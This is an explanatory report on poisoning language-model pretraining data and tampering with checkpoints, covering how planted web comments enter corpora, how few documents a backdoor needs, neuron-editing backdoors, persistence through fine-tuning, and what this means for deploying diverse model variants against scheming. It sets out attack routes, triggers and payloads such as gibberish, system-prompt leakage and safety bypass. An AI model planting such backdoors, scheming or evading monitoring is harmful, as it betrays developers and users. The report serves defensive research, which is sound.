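# Poisoned Pretraining Data and the Backdoors That Every Post-Trained Variant Can Inherit

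## Base models, their variants and hidden behaviours

Pretraining data poisoning attacks a language model through the text it learns from. An attacker publishes documents on the web, a developer collects them along with trillions of words of ordinary writing, and the trained model picks up a behaviour the developer never intended. Developers usually train one large general-purpose model, called the base model, then train it further to make several products. All of these products may inherit a behaviour that entered the base model. This possibility matters for a proposal in AI safety research to run several differently trained models side by side, in the hope that they will not all go wrong together.

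### How developers build a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that the tokens that came next in the training text become more probable. It does this by minimising the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The formula is the same whether the text is true or false, and whether its author is friendly or hostile. A model has to learn grammar, facts, computer code and the habits of many sorts of writer to predict web pages well, and it gains most of its knowledge at this stage.

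Recent base models are pretrained on trillions of tokens. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers released the data and intermediate models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.1 trillion for another fully open model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from the K2 Team, gives 15.1 trillion for the largest and about 22 trillion for four of the smaller ones. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the K2 material are synthetic, meaning that AI models wrote or rewrote them.

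Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. At this stage, Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens of selected text, then on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The largest K2-Horizon model was midtrained on about 1.9 trillion tokens. Both developers also mixed in data resembling that used in later stages, such as instructions, worked reasoning and agent transcripts. The result is still a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably act as an assistant.

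Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on example conversations, and usually only the assistant's turns count toward the loss. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses 9.01 million examples containing 44.5 billion tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 330 billion SFT tokens, about 2% of the number used in its pretraining and midtraining combined.

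Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. *mSFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning mixtures, reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 (Olmo 3's predecessor) had 939,334 SFT examples and 366,700 preference pairs. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate model to score responses as people would, then trains the assistant to get high scores.

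Developers usually train for safety without a separate objective, by including harmful requests with refusals or safe answers among the SFT examples and preference pairs. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) did this with a public dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, using it first for SFT and then for DPO.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no example answers. The model attempts a maths problem or a programming task, a program checks the result, and training then makes successful attempts more likely, so the training text is mostly the model's own output. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) count about 18.7 billion tokens in this stage for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and 564 million for Olmo 3 Instruct, which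 answers directly. Developers order the stages differently. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning from one midtrained checkpoint, merged their weights into a single model, and did SFT last.

### A model that switches to German

Suppose someone posts many documents online that begin in English and switch to German after an odd three-word phrase. A model pretrained on enough of them learns to predict German after the phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this kind of switch in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They took a public 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its pretraining and continued pretraining it with such documents in the data. The makers of Gaperon, a family of open English-French models, deliberately planted one in models they released for others to study.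 *Gaperon* (2025) reports 25,600 documents for the German switch, each of which appeared once in training.

Placing those documents in the corpus is poisoning. The phrase is the trigger, and the switch to German is the payload. The backdoor is the whole hidden behaviour, in which the model writes German when the phrase is present and ordinary English otherwise. The poison rate is the share of training tokens that the attacker supplied, so a rate of 0.1% means a billion tokens in every trillion.

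Attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. Gaperon's developers tested the phrase in 1,000 web documents that were not in the training data. The 24-billion-parameter model switched to German in 99.0% of cases, the 8-billion model in 98.3% and the 1.5-billion model in 89.6%. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each test allows. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allows 32 attempts at each prompt and counts a success if the payload appears in any of them, on the grounds that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A model that switched to German in 5% of single attempts would score 81% under this rule if the attempts were independent.

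Persistence is how much of an attack's effect remains after clean training, which is further training on unpoisoned data. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it still has a measurable effect after SFT and DPO, compared with an unpoisoned model. This standard is fairly easy to meet. If a trigger made the model switch to German 99% of the time before clean training and only 10% after, the attack would still count as persistent, provided the unpoisoned model hardly ever switched to German. Several experiments have found pretraining backdoors that meet the standard, some by a wide margin.

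Ordinary tests miss the German switch because the test prompts do not contain the trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured how often the model keeps to its language when a text has no trigger (clean accuracy) and when it has a phrase that resembles the trigger (near-trigger accuracy). The backdoor lowered neither in the models they checked, so a tester who tried a similar phrase would have seen nothing odd. Guessing the phrase at random is impractical because a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10¹² three-word phrases. Capability scores look normal too. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter poisoned models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

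### False beliefs and general dispositions

An attacker can also poison a model without using a trigger. Zhang and colleagues trained some of their models on slanted or false comparisons, for example that one brand of printer is better than another, or that the shorter of two rivers is the longer. They wrote simulated conversations about 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and counted the attack as successful when the trained model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. This kind of poisoning affects every user who asks about the subject. It is easier to find than a backdoor, at least in principle, because anyone who asks the question and knows the answer will notice the error. In practice, nobody checks every fact, and a preference between printers has no correct answer to check against.

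An attacker who targets a general disposition, which is broader than a belief, wants to change how a model tends to behave on any subject, for example so that it deceives its users or favours one company's interests in all its advice. Fine-tuning experiments suggest that training can shift something this general. In "emergent misalignment", fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the reverse effect by taking a model that had no safety training and fine-tuning it on broad and narrow safety tasks, under four sets of written principles. They use the results to support the hypothesis that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines some of them. If that is right, an attacker might try to change which characters are available by writing the right kind of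 pretraining text. Their experiments do not test this, because they involve fine-tuning rather than poisoned pretraining data.

There is some reason to expect post-training to affect backdoors, beliefs and dispositions differently. It directly trains a model's general behaviour and corrects some factual errors along the way, but it has no obvious way to correct a backdoor whose trigger phrase appears in none of the post-training examples.

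### Several variants from one base

Developers also use post-training to differentiate their models. The Allen Institute made the Think and Instruct models from one Olmo 3 base, along with a set of RL-Zero models trained directly with RLVR, without SFT or DPO, on maths, code, instruction following or a mixture. In this report, variants are models that share a base but have different post-training recipes.

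Developers share a base mainly to save compute. According to Morrison and colleagues, the shared part of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models took about 1.12 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor). Post-training took about 97,000 more for Think and about 7,100 for Instruct. Training a separate base for each would have nearly doubled the total. Morrison and colleagues count one SFT stage in the shared part, so the two variants have more in common than their pretraining. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the base took about 47 calendar days and post-training about 9.

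Those figures cover only final runs, so they somewhat understate what post-training takes. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs made up more than 91% of the compute in every post-training stage, against 68.5% in pretraining, so developing a new recipe takes much more compute than its final run. Later training can even use more compute than pretraining the base. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, put 85% of the compute for its Composer 2.5 model into additional training and reinforcement learning. But Cursor avoided the expense of pretraining its own base by starting from Kimi K2.5, an open base model from Moonshot, which shows that models from different companies can also share a base.

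*Ensuring Safety in Mixed Deployment*, a February 2026 essay, proposes deliberately deploying a mix of variants instead of many copies of a single model. A model might scheme, that is, work towards hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, and if it is deployed as many copies, probably all of them scheme or none do. Some variants would have different constitutions, the written principles that a developer trains a model to follow. Others would have different training objectives. For example, one variant might be judged only on its final output, and another also on its written reasoning or internal activity. An earlier version, *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, also suggests varying the datasets and the reinforcement learning environments. The variants could then check one another's work, and a single honest one might expose the rest.

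Both essays favour techniques that apply late in training, again because of cost. Varying the early stages in N ways would take N pretraining runs, which the author considers prohibitively expensive, while N late-stage recipes need only one pretraining run, forked N times. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* also urges each leading laboratory to build many AIs on many constitutions, partly to reduce risk and partly for political legitimacy. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a mathematical argument that perfect alignment is impossible. The researchers conclude from it that society should want an ecosystem of AI systems with different goals, none of them dominant.

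Model diversity improves safety only under some conditions. If one honest model can prevent a disaster, a mixture is safer than many copies of one model. If one bad model can cause a disaster alone, for instance by copying itself to outside servers, a mixture mainly raises the chance that at least one bad model is present. *Ensuring Safety in Mixed Deployment* argues that the honest minority has the stronger effect, but it lists mechanisms for each side without measuring them.

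The same essay proposes measuring how related two models are by their kinship, the fraction of training steps they share before they diverge. If a developer made two variants of the largest K2-Horizon model, each with its own 330 billion tokens of SFT after a shared 17 trillion, their kinship would be about 98%, counted in tokens instead of steps.

Varying the post-training recipe helps with faults that arise in post-training, because a badly worded principle or an exploitable reward in one recipe need not appear in the next. But a backdoor in the base model is there before the recipes diverge. Engineers call this danger common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail because of one shared fault. The essay's formal model allows for a shared fault in the base, and it also gives each variant some independent probability of departing from the base. Whether a poisoned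 base cancels the benefit of varied post-training depends on how large that probability is for a real backdoor. The usual kinds of clean training might all remove the behaviour, or none might. If only some do, a developer who does not know about the backdoor would include one of them only by luck.

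## How poisoned documents reach the base model, and how many it takes

An attacker who wants to backdoor a base model by poisoning its training data must get planted documents through the crawling, extraction and filtering that turn web pages into a corpus, and enough of them must remain for the model to learn the behaviour. Someone who can alter the model's stored weights can skip both steps.

### Getting text into the corpus

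Early work focused on sources that attackers know developers will use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, described two such sources. Some published datasets list web addresses instead of including the content, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and control what later users download. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, which many corpora include. According to Souly and colleagues, the 2023 paper argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus.

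The second figure depends heavily on the corpus, since it implies that Wikipedia supplies about 4% of the tokens. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. If an attacker altered 6.5% of those, about 0.004% of all documents in the corpus would be poisoned. Wikipedia's share of tokens may differ from its share of documents, but it is clearly a small part of this recent corpus.

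Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which supplies 97% of Dolma 3's documents. Graf and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could get text into a corpus through other people's ordinary web pages. Many pages accept text from strangers, mostly in comment sections, and spammers and propagandists already post there automatically. The attacker in this scenario does not know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's code or data, but can run the filtering tools that some developers publish.

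Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that a planted comment ends up in the corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then took saved copies of pages with comments and replaced the comments with poisoned question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words. When they ran the tool that Dolma 3's makers used to strip out menus and other clutter, 71.9% of the planted comments remained. Of the pages, 28.8% passed rules about length, repetition and blocked sites, 40.4% of those passed English-language filters, and 47.1% of what was left passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% passed every filter. The researchers posted nothing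 on live sites, but they checked that posting works on their own installations of WordPress, the software behind most of the comment sections they found.

Most of these losses have little to do with the poison. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for poisoned pages, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. The filters score whole pages, so a 37-word comment probably changes a long page's score very little. This may also be why the survival rate did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived.

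An attacker who wants n documents in the corpus must try about n/p pages, where p is the chance that an attempt gets a document included. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for one kind of backdoor. At p = 0.0013, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get that many included. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider within reach of automated commenting.

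This number could be too high or too low. It assumes that the attacker tries pages at random, and 96.6% of pages have no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300, successful posts. But in a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that required no account, and some sites have bot protections that don't show in a saved copy of the page. The sampled pages were also already in Common Crawl, so the estimate leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears. It also relies on one developer's published filters, and the large AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

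A bigger problem is that the survival rate and the figure of 250 come from different kinds of text. Souly and colleagues used documents that averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens of fluent English. Neither experiment shows that 250 comments of that length could install a backdoor, or that long passages of gibberish would pass the filters at the same rate. The figure of 190,000 is therefore a rough guide to the scale of the effort.

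### Routes and poisons that fail

Advertising fails as a route for poisoned text because Common Crawl stores each page as the server sends it, before a browser runs the scripts that fetch the advertisements. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. Advertising would otherwise seem easier than comments, because an advertiser can buy space on thousands of sites through automated exchanges without asking the owners.

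They then reloaded 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most of the slots (75.9%) now contained an advertisement inside a separate frame, whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers. About two thirds of it was Google's automatic topic suggestions and the rest was stray code. They left out sponsored articles and other advertisements that a site's owner approves individually, which an attacker would find hard to place in large numbers.

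Developers now use language models to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some of the poison that got into the corpus. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in documents that had already passed every filter, using between 257 and 310 documents for each kind. They then had a small OpenAI model paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Poison that pairs a trigger with gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and poison that teaches a model to repeat its instructions after a trigger survived in 1.0%. A third kind is meant to make the model answer harmful requests when it sees a trigger. The harmful content survived 70.0% of the time, but the trigger, which the backdoor needs to work, survived in only 6.7% of documents. Belief claims, such as a statement that one brand is better than another, survived in 65.3% of documents, although only 34.3%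 kept the question-and-answer format.

Paraphrasing a passage keeps its meaning and drops meaningless strings. It therefore works well against the meaningless triggers common in experiments, but much less well against slanted claims, which need no trigger. A trigger with some meaning, such as a reference to a particular event, might also be more likely to survive. If a developer also trains on the original pages, any poison in those pages stays in the training data.

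### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe the attacker's share of the data as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of their pretraining data. If an attack needed a fixed percentage, large models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. To poison 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, an attacker would have to place 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each, which few attackers could do.

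Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving each about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of compute. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. For each of these eight configurations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

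The poisoned documents began as ordinary text and turned to gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor is a denial-of-service attack, since it makes the model useless whenever the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. They compared the perplexity of the text each model generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They treated an increase of 50 as the point where the text had visibly broken down.

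The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens (250 × 1,680), which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked about equally well in the largest and smallest models, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

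This rules out a fixed percentage over the range they tested, since the required number of poisoned documents would then have grown about twentyfold. It doesn't show that the number is exactly constant, because they tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents. The minimum could therefore differ by a factor of about two between model sizes without changing the pattern of successes and failures. The paper's title uses the term "near-constant", which seems right.

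The experiments with the switch to German gave similar results. Souly and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% and found that the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. The amount of earlier clean training also made little difference. They took versions of the model from about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through pretraining, and trained each on entirely poisoned batches with the same learning rate. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches.

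Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the formula that best fits these results, the required number grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The formula for pretraining has no term for dataset size, although the researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

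Graf and colleagues' results offer an independent check, although they designed their experiment around poison rates. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with comments that favoured one company over a rival, using three pairs of companies. Much as Zhang and colleagues had, they measured how often the model gave the planted preference the higher probability. An unpoisoned 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 52.5% of the time, and one with a poison rate of 0.1% did so 71.5% of the time, though SFT later removed most of the difference. Comments without "question" and "answer" labels worked almost as well on the base model.

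At the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, the attack moved the smallest model by 3.0 percentage points and the largest by 11.2, but the largest also saw more poisoned tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at that rate the smallest received about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest about 520,000. The table pairs models that received similar numbers of poisoned tokens. In every row, the smaller model's poison rate is ten times the larger one's.

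| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Smaller model | Shift in points | Larger model | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000–280,000 | 65M | 9.5 | 709M | 11.1 |
| 520,000–600,000 | 150M | 16.0 | 1.3B | 11.2 |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65M | 18.6 | 709M | 17.6 |
| 5.2–6.0 million | 150M | 20.1 | 1.3B | 18.7 |

Three of the four pairs agree to within two points, despite the tenfold difference in rate. So the count seems to matter more than the percentage for slanted beliefs too. The dose is much larger, however. At about 50 tokens per comment, a shift of 11 points took 5,000 to 10,000 comments. Most were repeats, since Graf and colleagues used only 40 different comments for each pair of companies. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, getting that many comments into the data would mean trying 4 to 8 million randomly chosen pages.

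### Why the count might matter more than the percentage

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which roughly offsets the dilution expected from the additional clean text they usually train on. The dilution may be weak in any case, because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so puts little direct pressure on what the model has learned to write after it. Still, Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor that made the model switch to German.

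Souly and colleagues also have a more specific hypothesis, that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps that include poison. A gradient step is the single adjustment that the training program makes to the weights after each batch of examples, based on an average over the whole batch. Fifty poisoned documents in one batch contribute to only one step, while the same documents spread over 50 batches contribute to 50 steps, each of which builds on the ones before. When Souly and colleagues made poison 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in each poisoned batch, they found that the denser batches needed more poisoned samples to reach the same success rate. They leave the hypothesis for others to test.

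If the hypothesis is right, poisoned documents on the open web will be spread efficiently across batches without any effort by the attacker, because a few hundred documents in a corpus of billions will almost all fall in different batches. Souly and colleagues found that grouping poisoned samples made the attack less efficient only when a batch contained many of them, which they do not expect in a realistic attack.

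The required number does depend on other training settings. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, reducing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The threshold might therefore be well above or below 250 in a different training setup, even if the amount of clean text hardly affects it.

### How far the 250-document result extends

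The largest models in the experiment trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to about 23 times as many, and 250 poisoned documents would be roughly 0.000007% of that data. Developers also now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on well over 100, while Souly and colleagues used at most 40, and only for their two smaller sizes. Their results don't suggest that the pattern breaks down at larger scales, but applying the figure of 250 to any current frontier model is an extrapolation.

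The payloads were also simple, since a model needs no skill to produce gibberish and already knew the German it was made to switch to. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular context, might need more data. Hu and colleagues have since planted a backdoor of that kind, and their 4-billion-parameter agent still ran the attacker's command in some tests at a poison rate of 0.0005%.

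More important for the question of variants, Souly and colleagues measured most of these backdoors before any post-training and did not put them through a realistic version of it. In a small simulation, they took the model that switches to German and fine-tuned it to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. But this fine-tuning trained directly against the payload, which a developer unaware of the backdoor would have no reason to do. So 250 documents can be enough to put a simple backdoor in a base model, but putting one in every variant may take more.

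### Poison that does not contain the payload

In all of these experiments, the planted text contains the behaviour the attacker wants, so a developer who searched the corpus for passages that suddenly turn into gibberish or German would have some chance of finding it. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) showed in *Winter Soldier* that poisoned text need not contain the behaviour. They taught language models secret responses to secret prompts when neither the prompts nor the responses appeared anywhere in the training corpus.

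Such indirect poisoning is possible because every gradient step adjusts weights that the model uses for many kinds of text, so training on one subject can change its predictions on another. Bouaziz and colleagues used an optimisation method to find texts that push a model's weights towards producing the secret response during training. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough in models they pretrained from scratch, and the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not fall. That rate is low, but it could be up to about 30 times what Souly and colleagues needed for their largest model.

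The work was defensive. The owner of a dataset could plant such a secret and later query a model to find out whether its developer had used the data without permission. The probability of a false match was below 10⁻⁵⁵, so an owner could be very confident that the data was used. That figure does not measure how reliably an attacker could produce a harmful action, and a memorised response to a particular prompt is much more limited than a backdoor that works in varied contexts. Still, the result means that a developer cannot rule out poisoning by searching the corpus for the unwanted behaviour.

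### Tampering with the checkpoint

An attacker who can change a model's checkpoint, the file that stores its weights, can plant a backdoor without using the web. *Lazare, veni foras*, published in November 2026 by Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues, describes a method for doing this called Lazarus. Some neurons (individual units in the network) are almost inactive on ordinary text. Lazarus rewrites the weights of a few of these so that each becomes active when a trigger appears and forces one token of the payload into the output. A payload of six or seven tokens takes about as many neurons.

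Zeng and colleagues edited seven neurons out of more than 12,000 in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for agents that work at a command line. They needed only 23 example sessions to tune the edit. The model then produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of the trigger-free sessions they checked. The method was less reliable on Qwen3.6-27B, where editing six neurons gave 51.0% success with 23 example sessions and 83.7% with about 2,400. They report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core idea autonomously in February 2026.

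These tests used a short, harmless command, and The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) notes that a test counted as a success once the model wrote the command, so the figures don't show how often an attacker could carry a real attack through to the end. When Nemotron generated text freely, it produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions, and in one setup it also did so in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. After the edit, Qwen's pass rate on a test of agent tasks fell from 46.6% to 42.1%, a drop that someone without the original model's score would probably not notice.

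The attacker's obstacle is getting access. The Hacker News lists who could have it: an insider, someone with a stolen account, someone who has broken into a build pipeline, and anyone who publishes a modified model on a public hub. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that this exposes both the models a company develops internally and the ones it downloads. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

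If an attacker alters the base model before the post-training recipes diverge, every variant starts with the edit. Where several companies build on the same downloaded base, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, the edit could reach all of their products. Altering one finished assistant, or poisoning a fine-tuning dataset that only one recipe uses, leaves the other variants unaffected. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses such attacks on the post-training supply chain, in which poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause a coding agent to run malicious code.

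The edit would still have to survive post-training. Zeng and colleagues measured their success rates on models that had already been post-trained, so those rates don't show whether it would. There is some reason to expect the edit to last, because training changes a neuron's output weights roughly in proportion to how active the neuron is, and these neurons are almost inactive unless the trigger appears. But post-training also changes the rest of the network, including the signals that activate the edited neurons, so the backdoor might fail even if its own weights hardly change.

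A tampered checkpoint is also easier to detect than poisoned data in one respect, because a developer whose checkpoint was altered in storage may have a clean copy to compare it with. If the base model learned the backdoor during pretraining, there is no clean copy, since the original weights already contain the backdoor. Reliable detection requires a comparison with the original, unmodified weights, according to one of the Microsoft researchers whom Pogorelec quotes. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can identify edits to a checkpoint. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints without the original for comparison, but also falsely flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

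## What survives supervised fine-tuning and preference training in chat models

A few hundred poisoned documents can put a simple backdoor in a base model, but most people only use post-trained models, and post-training might remove the backdoor. Before October 2024, researchers had studied this only indirectly. In *Sleeper Agents*, for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors by fine-tuning models that had already been pretrained, and found that later safety training mostly failed to remove them. Zhang and colleagues ran the first direct test by poisoning the pretraining data and measuring the effect on the finished chat models.

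### How the first direct test worked

Zhang and colleagues used the code for OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute, to pretrain models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of Dolma. In the main runs, 0.1% of the tokens (100 million) were poison, scattered at random through the data. Each poisoned model received one of four attacks. Including some runs at lower poison rates, there were 35 poisoned models, one for each combination of size and attack setting. No run was repeated, so it is hard to know how much the results would vary by chance.

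The post-training was based on the recipe for Meta's Llama 3. Supervised fine-tuning used OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written mostly by people, and the preferred replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. Any replies that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe were left out. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then used the same two datasets.

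This is light training by current standards. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports 10,968 complete conversation trees, each with an opening message and all the replies that branch from it. HH-RLHF adds many more examples, but Ettinger and colleagues list about 2.15 million prompts in the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct.

The poisoned documents looked like transcripts of chats between a user and an assistant. Zhang and colleagues wrote them in the chat formats of five existing models. None matched the format their own models would learn in post-training, because a real attacker would not know which format a developer would use. A backdoor therefore had to carry over to a new chat format to appear in the finished model, which made the test fairly demanding. But the test also favored the attacker, since few attackers could place 100 million tokens of poison in a corpus.

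Zhang and colleagues count any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model as persistence, so the term covers both a model that nearly always responds to its trigger and one whose answers slightly favour a brand. They could not easily measure the success of most attacks before post-training because the base models did not yet hold conversations, so they gave only sample outputs from that stage. Their results show how strong each attack was after post-training, but not how much of it post-training had removed.

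### Gibberish after a trigger

In the documents for the gibberish attack, a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with random characters, different ones each time. To test the finished models, Zhang and colleagues added the trigger to ordinary instructions from a public dataset. They counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate language model was above 100.

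The poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts even after SFT and DPO, so post-training did little or nothing to remove the backdoor. On prompts without the trigger, the responses of poisoned and unpoisoned models had indistinguishable perplexity.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack at lower poison rates, down to 0.0001%. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size, and the attack still clearly persisted at 0.001%. At 0.001%, the poison amounts to 1 million tokens, not far from the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to install a similar backdoor. But Zhang and colleagues probably used many more documents, since a million tokens would make several thousand of their short chats if each took a few hundred tokens.

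The earlier work partly fills the gap that Souly and colleagues left by not testing realistic post-training, but they point out that its larger models had too little pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 14 tokens per parameter, compared with the standard 20, while the 604-million-parameter model trained on about 166. A backdoor might fare differently in a large model that has seen much more clean text.

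Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments only approximate pretraining at industrial scale. They suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs and check how many remain at the end of the pipeline. The Gaperon models, released since then, contain a backdoor of this kind that makes them switch to German.

### Repeating the private prompt

The second attack makes a model reveal its hidden prompt, the instructions a company usually gives a chat model when building a product on it. The prompt may contain private information or work the company wants to protect. In the poisoned documents, the user's message is an ordinary request followed by the trigger, and the assistant repeats the request word for word.

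Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the prompt appeared in the response. They found the longest series of tokens that occurred in the same order in both, allowing gaps, and divided its length by the length of the prompt. They sampled up to ten responses to each prompt and kept the highest score, since a real attacker could also try several times. An ordinary answer can score above zero because it usually reuses some words from the question.

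In the models with more than 1 billion parameters, the backdoor leaked more of the prompt than a hand-written query designed to extract prompts from unpoisoned models, and its leakage grew faster as the attacker took more samples. In the 604-million-parameter model, the backdoor did slightly worse than the query. This comparison is a stricter test than the paper's definition of persistence requires, because the hand-written query already extracts some prompts from a clean model.

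In the original preprint, Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that more capable models are more vulnerable to poisoning. In the version published in 2025, they claimed only that this attack needs a large model. The narrower claim seems better supported, since they found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability for the other three attacks. Very small models may be unable to repeat a long passage accurately, though they need no skill to produce random characters.

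### Complying with harmful requests

The third attack is meant to create a safety bypass, a trigger that makes the model comply with any harmful request. Each poisoned document combines a harmful request from HH-RLHF with the trigger and an unsafe reply. Zhang and colleagues tested the finished models on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and used a classifier to judge the responses. Poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than unpoisoned ones when the trigger was present.

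According to the published version of the paper, the models could not reliably produce the backdoor behaviour even before safety training, so SFT and DPO had no working bypass to remove. The preprint had attributed the backdoor's apparent removal to safety fine-tuning, which it said "overwrites the backdoor", but the published version withdraws that explanation.

The models may have been too weak. To comply with a harmful request, a model has to write a coherent and relevant answer, and these models were trained on only 5% of the data used for a full OLMo run. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained original. It scored 25% on ARC-Challenge, about what guessing would give on the mostly four-choice science questions. Zhang and colleagues considered the overall gap small enough for their models to be reasonable stand-ins for fully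 trained ones. That seems fair for the gibberish attack, but less so for a payload that depends on the model's ability to write.

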